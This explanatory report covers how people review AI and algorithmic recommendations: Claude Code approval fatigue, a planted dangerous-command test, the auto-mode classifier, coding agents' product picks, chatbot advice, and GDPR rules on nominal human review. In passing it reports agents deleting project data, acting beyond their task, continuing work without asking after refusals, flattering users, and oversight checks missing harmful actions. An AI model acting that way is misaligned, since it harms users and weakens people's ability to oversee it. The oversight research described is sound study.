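To find out whether overrides help, an institution has to check individual cases. A second clerk could decide all 50 overridden applications again, without seeing the recommendation or the first clerk's decision, and do the same for a random sample of accepted ones. In Office B, a reliable second clerk would agree with the program's recommendation in 46 of the 50. In Office A, that clerk would agree with the first clerk's override every time, but would also find about three mistakes in every 100 accepted recommendations.

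## Approval prompts in an AI coding agent

Bail judges and hotline workers decide about one person at a time, while a programmer using an AI coding agent may have to accept or reject dozens or hundreds of small recommendations a day.

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it act on a computer as well as write text. If a programmer asks it to fix a bug in a website, it can search the files, edit them, run tests and publish the result. But the commands it runs can also delete data, expose passwords or change a system that customers are using, and these effects may leave no trace in the finished code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, mentions an agent that misread an instruction and deleted parts of a project from a remote server.

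For this reason Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for permission before it edited a file or ran a command. Each permission prompt is a recommendation, since the agent proposes an action that the user can reject. Nothing happens until the user answers, so the proposed action is not a default, unlike the pre-filled number of tablets on a prescription.

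### Why users reject plans more often than commands

Users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They rejected 39% of plans, in which Claude Code describes how it will do a task before starting it. The override rate was therefore 13 times as high for plans as for prompts.

The two requests differ in at least four ways:

| | Permission prompt | Plan |
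|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Up to hundreds a day | Typically one for a whole task |
| Stakes | Usually one small step, occasionally serious damage | The direction of all the work that follows |
| Legibility | Often a single line of code | A description in ordinary language |
| Cost of refusal | Interrupts work in progress | Low, because the work has not started |

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the most common kind of prompt, which shows a raw command on one line, gives users the least information. Plans and previews of edits give them the most. Even a short command can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that looks routine but runs a setup script, so a user who approves it also approves whatever code the script contains.

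Refusing a command can also create problems. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. After one interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, it stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Another complained that with approval prompts, "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

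How much each difference matters cannot be determined from Anthropic's figures. Plans may also need changes more often than commands do, and people who ask for plans may be more careful users. To test these explanations, Anthropic could randomly give some users a plain description of each command, or fewer prompts, and see whether they reject a larger share. The figures do show that users don't approve everything Claude proposes.

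An agent may strongly influence even a user who rejects many of its plans. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) measured this influence in a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts, who used Claude Code to study data and recommend a policy. At four points in the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. By the formula for a moved threshold, reversing the agent's preference would change 72% of these decisions (0.86 + 0.86 − 1).

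The effect on the final policy recommendation was smaller (17 percentage points) and not statistically significant. When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

### What a 97% approval rate leaves out

A high approval rate does not by itself show inattention. If 30 of 1,000 proposed commands are unwanted, a user with perfect judgement approves 97%. Similarly, doctors dismiss most drug alerts because real hazards are rare.

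The approval rate is also almost useless for judging whether a user catches dangerous commands. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 commands are dangerous, and that the user rejects 290 others for ordinary reasons, such as an edit to the wrong file. The approval rate is 97.0% if the user also rejects all 10 dangerous commands, and 97.1% if the user rejects only one of them.

Most rejections may well have ordinary reasons. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Asked why they step in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

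Anthropic's 97% approval rate covers only prompts users saw, and many users had arranged to see fewer. By June 2026, half of the active users of the terminal version had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. Users therefore let through an even larger share of the agent's actions than the approval rate suggests.

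Surveys provide more direct evidence of inattention. Anthropic calls it "approval fatigue" when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 34% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action, such as accessing the internet or deleting data, without close review. The share was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code.

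Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

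On the other hand, 77% of respondents told Salerno and colleagues that they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. If they do, they might approve nearly everything and still catch the few commands that matter. But people don't reliably report how carefully they check, as shown by the pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire alarm.

### A planted-error test with 1,053 testers

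To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no damage.

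Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also ran the commands through an automated check, which blocked 937 (89%). The other two numbers in this table can be calculated from how often the article says the tester and the check disagreed.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
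|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked and 5% of those it missed, so some of the same commands seem to have been hard for both to detect.

With 1,053 testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. It is much less certain that the figure applies to programmers at work. The testers had no project of their own for the agent to delete, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in the test environment could do real harm. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

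Other features of the test could have made people look better at catching dangerous commands than they are. Testers who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, while a real mistake can look like a sensible step. Airport officers did much better at spotting planted weapons in X-ray images, but finding weapons is their main task, while a programmer is trying to finish something else.

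The decline from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, but it could have other causes. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the planted command appeared. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. People who have seen 50 safe commands also have some reason to expect the next one to be safe.

Anthropic published the results when announcing a product change that the results supported, and the test compared people with the company's own product. The article does not report how often the testers rejected safe commands, which matters because a tester who rejected every command would catch all the dangerous ones. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that constant approval requests do not make people safer. But he pointed out that the check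 still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

Even with these limits, the test is strong evidence that a click on "approve" doesn't prove someone has assessed the command. Working programmers could detect dangerous commands at three times the test's rate of 13.6% and still miss most of them.

### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

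Users can supervise an agent by approving its actions in advance, or by watching it work and stopping it when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how Claude Code users combine the two as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

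More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary.

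The figures are also compatible with weaker supervision. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption. Interruptions per turn can also rise while interruptions per action fall. Suppose a new user's turns contain 5 actions each and an experienced user's contain 20. In 100 turns, the new user interrupts 5 times in 500 actions, or once per 100 actions. The experienced user interrupts 9 times in 2,000 actions, or less than once per 200.

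Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Because manual approval was the default, some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people learning how to change a setting they had never wanted.

Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions with less scrutiny when the agent did ask, and did not use more safeguards. This suggests that experienced users were not replacing one form of supervision with another. Only 20% of all the developers logged or audited what their agents did, but 57% said they watched the output and stepped in when needed, so many had not given up supervision altogether.

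Whether interrupting an agent can adequately replace approving its actions depends on the kind of mistake. A user who notices an agent rewriting the wrong part of a program can stop it and restore the old version, but an agent that deletes a database with no backup may finish before anyone reacts. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions by agents that other companies had built on its models were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same share applied to a programmer's agent that takes 500 actions a day, about four would be irreversible, and the programmer could consider four approval requests far more carefully than 500.

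Approving every action also becomes impractical as people use more agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

### The change of default in August 2026

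On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, allowing those it classifies as safe and blocking those it classifies as risky. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the new default to most of its Claude apps. By December, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions in current versions of Claude Code on all plans.

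Before the change, a proposed command waited for the user's approval. Now, if the user does nothing, it runs unless the check blocks it. Users can return to manual approval, and Anthropic did not alter the settings of people who had already chosen another mode. Research on pensions and prescriptions suggests that many of the others will keep the new default without much thought.

In August, Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reported that Claude worked nine times as long between interruptions as it had under the old default.

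Evidence from real use suggests that auto mode may also have reduced harm. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among these sessions, a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode at the time, so the two groups may have differed in skill or the tasks they gave the agent. The comparison also relies on another AI model's judgment of how serious the harm was.

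Users once decided which commands were too risky. Anthropic now writes the basic rules and changes them in new versions of the software. One update let an agent send code to more places within a project without approval. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, users and their employers can add rules or require human approval for chosen actions, such as every attempt to send code to a shared project. People who keep the built-in rules receive Anthropic's changes automatically.

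Anthropic is therefore in a similar position to the Polish labour ministry when the ministry adjusted its formula, except that Anthropic lets users read the built-in rules. A mistake in those rules could affect every project where the same situation arises.

Asking users to write the rules themselves may not solve this problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some answered a prompt for each action, some relied on an automated review, and some set their own rules in advance. Those who set rules mostly chose "ask me", which sent the decisions back to them later. Their rules blocked fewer of the actions that went beyond the task than either alternative did, and people had explicitly approved most of those that got through.

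Careful users may lose some protection under the new default. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. Auto mode's check then missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. When Anthropic changed the default in August, it still recommended that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

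## Product choices and personal advice from AI assistants

When a programmer asks a coding agent to add payments to a website, the agent also has to choose a payment company. The programmer may never have compared the options, and users approve nearly all of the permission prompts they see in Claude Code. Each choice affects only one project, but the same model may answer the same request for thousands of people, so its usual choice could affect a whole market. People also ask chatbots about their health, careers and relationships, and people who have never met get similar advice.

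### Which tools Claude Code picks

Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, measured these habits for the research firm Amplifying. They wrote 100 requests that named no product, such as "i need a database, what should i use". They tried the suitable ones on four small software projects with three Claude models, repeating each request three times, and collected 2,430 replies. They reset the project after every request so one choice could not affect the next. Another Claude Code agent read each reply and recorded the main tool it recommended, finding a clear pick in 2,073 of them.

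Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the requests with a newer model, Claude Fable 5. The table compares the most common answers to five kinds of request.

| Request | Three models, February 2026 | Fable 5, later run |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and publishing code automatically | GitHub Actions, 152 of 162 (94%) | GitHub Actions, 55 of 55 |
| Taking payments | Stripe, 64 of 70 (91%) | Stripe, 21 of 21 |
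| Ready-made buttons and menus | shadcn/ui, 64 of 71 (90%) | shadcn/ui, 11 of 21 (52%) |
| Switching features on and off | Custom code, 55 of 80 (69%) | Custom code, 32 of 45 (71%) |
| Storing data for quick reuse | Redis, 32 of 77 (42%) | Custom code, 16 of 28 (57%) |

The percentages leave out replies without a clear pick. Counting every reply, Claude Code chose Stripe in 64 of 90 replies to payment requests (71%) and GitHub Actions in 152 of 180 replies (84%). The 90 payment replies came from only ten combinations of request and project, so they are less varied than replies to 90 different combinations would be.

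Ong and Vikati recorded what the agent picked but did not measure how often developers changed the pick, or how often they would have made the same choice on their own. Many developers would choose GitHub Actions anyway, especially if they already keep their code on GitHub. A tool may dominate the picks because it is better or because it appears more often in the training data, and the study could not separate the two. Amplifying also sells private benchmarks to software companies that want agents to pick their products, so it benefits if people believe these picks matter.

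### Changes between models and agents

The clearest sign of possible influence is that recommendations can change with the model. To connect one JavaScript project to its database, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked a tool called Prisma 79% of the time and its newer rival Drizzle 21%. Claude Opus 4.6 picked Drizzle every time. Each figure comes from at most 15 replies.

Suppose 10,000 developers ask for such a tool, 80% of them keep whatever the agent picks, and half of the others choose Prisma. With the older model, 7,320 projects use Prisma: 6,320 because the agent picked it and 1,000 because the developers chose it themselves. With the newer model, only the 1,000 whose developers chose it themselves use Prisma. Prisma loses most of its new users although no developer has turned against it, much as applicants in the welfare office lose benefits when a manager moves a threshold.

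The most common answer changed in six of the 19 kinds of tool that Amplifying compared between the February study and Fable 5. The share of custom code rose from 11% of picks for Sonnet 4.5 to 21% for Fable 5. More custom code reduces the agent's influence on which supplier is chosen, but it may not make projects more varied, since one model could write similar code with similar mistakes for thousands of projects.

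Using another company's agent changes some answers. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, on 12 kinds of request. Their most common answer was the same for seven of them, and for six of those seven it was custom code. The comparison did not cover payments or automatic testing, so it cannot show whether Codex favours Stripe and GitHub Actions as strongly as Claude does.

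Two of the largest gaps involved products that the agents' makers own. Claude Code picked Bun, which runs JavaScript programs and which Anthropic bought in December 2025, in 63% of 30 replies, while Codex picked it in 13%. Codex picked Statsig, a testing service that OpenAI had bought, in 27% of 75 replies, and Claude Code never picked it. Amplifying describes these gaps as correlational, because differences in training data or documentation could also produce them. Opus 4.6's training data ended in August 2025, so it probably did not include the Bun purchase. A developer who sees only the recommendation cannot tell whether ownership influenced it.

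### How often people follow personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The 2,302 participants, a representative UK sample, each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% returned to say what they had done since.

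In the groups that discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot also made suggestions about hobbies to the control group, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them. Even when the advice had high stakes, more than 60% said they had followed it. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%.

These adherence rates include people who would have done the same thing anyway. The gap of 16 percentage points between the groups does not measure influence either, because the control group received advice about different things and so does not show what people with the same problems would have done alone. Participants may also have misremembered, or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. A better test would randomly give people one of two reasonable suggestions and record which one they acted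 on, as another trial did with policy analysts who used Claude Code.

The advice had no detectable lasting benefit. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem reported lower well-being than people who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. A purpose-built tool did slightly better in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), improving some of students' positive emotions but having no significant effect on negative ones.

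Rare mistakes can also reach many people at scale. Luettgau and colleagues filtered out potentially harmful messages before anyone saw them. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one. At that rate, a million similar conversations would expose nearly 10,000 people.

Other trials provide better evidence that chatbots change what people think. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) re-examines a trial by Soh and colleagues in which people thought about their careers for ten days, either with a GPT-4o agent or in a written journal. Those who used the agent were less committed to their career plans afterward than those who kept a journal. Both groups had considered the same subject, so the difference suggests that the agent influenced its users, though some participants may have had good reason to reconsider.

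*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly. In the paper's own trial, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. How useful they found it and how close they felt to it changed mainly with repeated use rather than with personalisation. A single 20-minute conversation may therefore be a poor guide to how much a chatbot influences someone who consults it every evening.

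Similar advice does not always make people behave alike. Stanford University (2026) reports research in which chatbots tended to affirm users' behavior in personal conflicts, even when that behavior was harmful or illegal. Users became more convinced they were right and less empathetic. If two friends quarrel and each consults the same chatbot, it may tell both that they are right, and the quarrel may get worse.

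### Why a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Economists and computer scientists have studied shared advice most closely in hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms, each of which ranks applicants using either its own recruiter or a more accurate shared algorithm. The firms hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked applicant still available.

A small example shows how algorithmic monoculture can do harm. Suppose two firms are considering the same three applicants. Ana would be worth 10 to either firm, Ben 1, and Cara 0. A correct ranking puts them in that order, while a mistaken one puts Ana last, behind Ben and Cara. Each firm's recruiter makes this mistake half the time, independently of the other. An algorithm makes it only 30% of the time, but gives both firms the same ranking.

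1. If both firms use recruiters, one of them hires Ana unless both recruiters overlook her, which happens 25% of the time. The firms hire Ana and Ben (worth 11) in 75% of cases and Ben and Cara (worth 1) in the rest, for an average of 8.5.
2. If both use the algorithm, nobody hires Ana 30% of the time, and the average falls to 8.0.
3. If one firm uses the algorithm and the other a recruiter, both overlook Ana only 15% of the time, and the average rises to 9.5.

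The mixture is best for the two firms together, but neither wants to be the one with the recruiter. The table shows what a firm can expect from its own hire.

| | Other firm uses a recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses a recruiter | 4.25 | 3.85 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 5.65 | 4.00 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and receive 4.00 each. They would have received 4.25 each if both had used their recruiters.

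The loss can be small, and it does not always occur. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, each of three firms sees its expected result fall from about 0.552 to 0.551. In another, the total for two firms falls by about 4%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market. In the example with Ana, if the algorithm overlooked her only 20% of the time, two firms that shared it would get 9.0 in total, more than with two recruiters.

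Whether sharing a ranking is safer also depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose the usual error is to overrate Cara and put her first. Two firms with the same mistaken list cannot both hire her, so the second gets Ana. Two separate recruiters have two chances to make the mistake, so sharing a ranking is safer in this case. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found ranking models in which sharing makes no difference, and cases in which a firm does better with its competitor's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

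The example relies on scarcity, since only one firm can hire Ana. Any number of websites can use Stripe, so the same argument does not show that developers lose when they all choose it. They do face other risks. A failure at Stripe would affect all of them at once, and a better newcomer might never get enough users to prove itself. Some personal advice also involves scarcity. If a chatbot sends a thousand people after the same job, they get in each other's way, which would not happen if it advised them all to sleep more.

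### Whether language models make choices more alike

The harm from monoculture would be smaller if different companies' models gave different answers. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten models from ten companies repeatedly choose between two invented applicants for a job. They compared the base version of each model, which has learned to predict text, with the post-trained version, which the company has trained further to act as an assistant.

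Post-training made the models better at choosing applicants whose skills and experience matched the job. It also made their decisions much more alike. The share of applicants whom all ten models rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. If each model had decided by coin flip, the share would have been about 0.1%.

In a test by Bone and colleagues, the rate of rejection by all ten models ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by age, race and gender. Good recruiters would also agree on many rejections, and each applicant faced only one rival, so rejection by all ten models is not the same as being shut out of every job. But the post-trained versions were 3.6% less likely than the base versions to choose older applicants, a shift that appeared in eight of the ten models. Human employers who discriminate differ widely in how much they do so, and an applicant can try elsewhere, but a bias that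 most models share leaves fewer places to try.

This evidence covers models' choices, not the choices of people who use them. To show that assistants make people more alike, a trial would have to compare how varied decisions are in a group with an assistant and a group without one. People also share habits that don't come from assistants. The University of Bath's *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list* (2025) reports that both people and chatbots tend to recommend doing more, such as starting yoga, rather than giving something up.

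### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could have "an outsized effect on society". They want it to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, encourage independent thinking and avoid "a homogenization of views". By default, it should not volunteer political opinions. But they criticise deliberately vague answers, and want Claude to say when it thinks something is false.

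OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. According to OpenAI, it prioritizes user and developer control, and both groups can override most of its guidelines. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists an objective point of view among the user-level defaults. His *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes a blunter default from the first version: "Don't try to change anyone's mind". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company does not want models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be judging moral questions for everyone.

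Both companies therefore treat influence mainly as a question of opinions and values. These rules fit less well when a user asks an agent to add payments, because the agent has to install a service and can't just write a balanced comparison of payment companies. The documents also describe intentions, which training may not achieve. For example, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to avoid flattery, but users in the research Stanford describes preferred agreeable chatbots, so companies have a commercial reason to build them.

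### One pick, several options or a question first

An assistant can name one product, list several or ask what the user needs. When Amplifying asked Codex and Claude Code for a service to test new features, Codex named Statsig as the best pick, and Claude Code ranked several options with PostHog first. A ranked list leaves more room for choice, but it can have much the same effect as a single pick if most people take the first entry. In Ong and Vikati's study, Claude Code asked a question instead of making a clear pick in only 136 of the 2,430 replies, or about 6%.

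A question is worth asking when users' needs differ and a poor fit causes serious problems. Suppose 100 developers want a payment tool, and 20 of them need one that handles foreign taxes. If the agent gives everyone the standard tool and each of the 20 loses an hour, they lose 20 hours in total. Asking each developer a one-minute question would prevent this and take 100 minutes in total. If only one developer in 100 needed the special tool, the question would take 100 minutes to save 60. Askell and Carlsmith similarly want Claude to ask when a request is truly ambiguous, but regard unnecessary questions in simple tasks as a fault.

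The case for a single strong recommendation is that many people would otherwise choose badly or not at all. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular advice on Reddit. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports that following AI advice would bring people's saving, spending and investing closer to what standard economic models recommend. Stanford's business school describes a simulation in which most users over 30 who followed such advice built up meaningful savings. By contrast, about 40% of the real people who wrote the prompts had less than $10,000. A plain instruction to save might have helped them more than a list of ten balanced options.

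But the same advice does not suit everyone. Stanford GSB also found that 83% of the replies mentioned liquidity, or keeping money within easy reach, although only 6% of users had raised it. The replies consistently favoured safe options such as savings accounts and government bonds, which could protect someone with no savings but cost a 30-year-old decades of growth. MIT Sloan reports that the AI also recommended too little gradual spending in retirement. A human adviser with the same habit would misdirect a few hundred clients, some of whom would hear something different from another adviser.

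An assistant can keep the benefit of recommending a single option while also saying when that option would stop being right. When Fable 5 wrote its own caching code, it explained that this suited a program running as a single process, and named Redis as the replacement if the project grew. All 16 of its custom solutions to that request named Redis in this way. The picks alone don't show whether developers read such notes and switch when the time comes. A company could find out by randomly varying which of two equally good tools its agent recommends, then checking a few months later which one each project still uses.

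## When the law treats a recommendation as the decision

A developer can replace a database that a coding agent picked badly, but someone who loses a loan or a job because of a computer's output usually can't reverse the decision. European law protects people against some automated decisions, but much of that protection disappears if a human made the decision. Institutions therefore have a reason to show that a person decided, even when that person only clicked "confirm".

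### Article 22 and the nominal reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the law's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

Organisations may make such decisions only when a contract with the person requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If they rely on a contract or consent, they must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. People also have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision.

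The word "solely" seems to make these rules easy to avoid. Suppose a welfare office's program refuses applications, and the office pays a clerk to confirm 600 of its recommendations in an eight-hour day, or one every 48 seconds. Article 22, read literally, would not apply, because a human took part in every decision.

*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes joint European guidelines under which organisations cannot escape Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement". The guidelines require more than a "token gesture", which leaves open how much more is needed.

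### The SCHUFA ruling

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. OQ asked the agency to give her the data it held about her and to erase some that she considered wrong.

SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

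A credit score is a prediction, since it does not propose an action. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, the judges held that it can nevertheless count as a decision under Article 22. They applied three conditions:

1. *There is a decision.* The GDPR does not define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
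2. *It is solely automated.* SCHUFA's software produces the score from personal data.
3. *It significantly affects the person.* The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

The ruling treats the agency's calculation, rather than the bank's refusal, as the legally important decision. That calculation is still automated even if a loan officer later signs the refusal. The officer matters only to the third condition, because a low score would affect applicants less if officers often lent to them anyway.

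The judges wanted to close a gap in people's rights. If the bank's refusal alone had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its scoring, and the bank could not have explained it because banks generally don't know how the scores work. The ruling makes this kind of scoring unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided such an exception, because the law regulated how companies use scores but not how agencies produce them.

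### How strong is "strongly"?

The ruling covers cases in which the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The judges also wrote that the score plays a "determining role" and that a low score leads to refusal in almost all cases, but they gave no figure. As Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, pointed out, the outcome depended on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding about how banks behave. If one bank refuses 98% of applicants with low scores and another refuses 60%, the same calculation could be an automated decision when SCHUFA sends it to the first bank but not to the second. SCHUFA would need to know how each bank uses its scores to know whether it was complying with the law.

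An override rate is evidence of whether a decision "draws strongly" on a score, but it does not settle the question, because it measures agreement rather than influence. Suppose 1,000 applicants score below a bank's cut-off and the bank refuses 970 of them, an override rate of 3%, which fits "almost all cases". If loan officers who could not see the scores would have refused 950 of these applicants because of their debts and income, the scores added only 20 refusals. If the officers would have refused 400, the scores added 570.

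If loan officers very rarely override low scores, a court could presume that the lender relies strongly on the score. The lender could then try to prove otherwise by having officers decide a random sample of applications without it. This would put the burden of proof on the lender, which has the records, rather than on someone like OQ, who does not.

It is also unclear how far the ruling extends beyond cases where a separate company produces the score. The judges stressed that their case involved three parties. A welfare office that runs its own program can explain how it works, so the gap that worried the judges is smaller. Eerste Kamer (2025), a Dutch senate document, summarises the ruling broadly, saying that Article 22 applies if the outcome depends mainly on an automated probability score, even though a human takes the final decision.

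In advice to the Dutch government, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that agencies may use algorithms to select cases for examination based on risk without a specific law authorizing it, provided that the agency first investigates and addresses the risk of discrimination and a person then meaningfully assesses each selected case. A program could therefore pick 500 benefit files for inspection, but Article 22 of the GDPR could apply if inspectors treated selection as proof of fraud.

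### What regulators count as meaningful review

According to the Dutch draft of March 2025, reviewers should be able to notice when an algorithm misinterprets data, ask for more information and correct the data. For example, an algorithm might treat an empty address field as suspicious when the person has a protected address, or a misplaced comma as a sign of fraud. The draft adds that reviewers need enough time, and the authority to reject a recommendation without fear of punishment. It cites Polish job centres, where a trainer warned staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check.

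The draft also covers screen design. A red risk score can make someone look guilty before the reviewer has read anything, and whatever appears first tends to anchor later judgement. The authority suggests mixing randomly chosen people in with those the algorithm flagged, so that reviewers can't assume everyone on the list is there for a good reason.

The Dutch authority suggests checking whether review works by counting how often reviewers change "yes" to "no" and "no" to "yes", and by inserting misleading data or outputs. It treats the counts as a starting point for investigation and sets no minimum. It also warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm. Its final guidance, published in July 2025, still includes monitoring of override rates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*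 (2025). The authority said in *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) that the guidance does not address when an outcome counts as a "decision", the point at issue in SCHUFA.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed it. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox) explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The matching rule for police, in the UK data protection legislation under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), also requires anyone assessing that involvement to consider how far profiling produced the decision.

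Automated decisions are easier to make lawfully in the UK than before. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describing a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a "right of challenge with safeguards". Organisations that automate decisions have less reason to pretend that a person made them, but protection depends more on whether the people they refuse complain. The European Commission also proposed moving away from a prohibition, according to the digital rights network EDRi (2026). EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise between member states did not include that change.

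The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* examined how employers use automated recruitment tools. Most employers thought the tools only supported their decisions, but the evidence indicated that the tools were in practice making them. In one case study, a tool rated candidates green, amber or red. The manager looked at the green candidates first and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers these rejections solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button to reject them. Human design of the scoring doesn't change this, because it happened long before any particular candidate applied.

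A single override rate could hide this problem. Suppose a manager reads the answers of 200 green candidates closely and rejects 80, then glances at 800 red candidates and advances four. The overall override rate is 8.4%, which might suggest independent judgement, but the rate is 40% for green candidates and only 0.5% for red ones.

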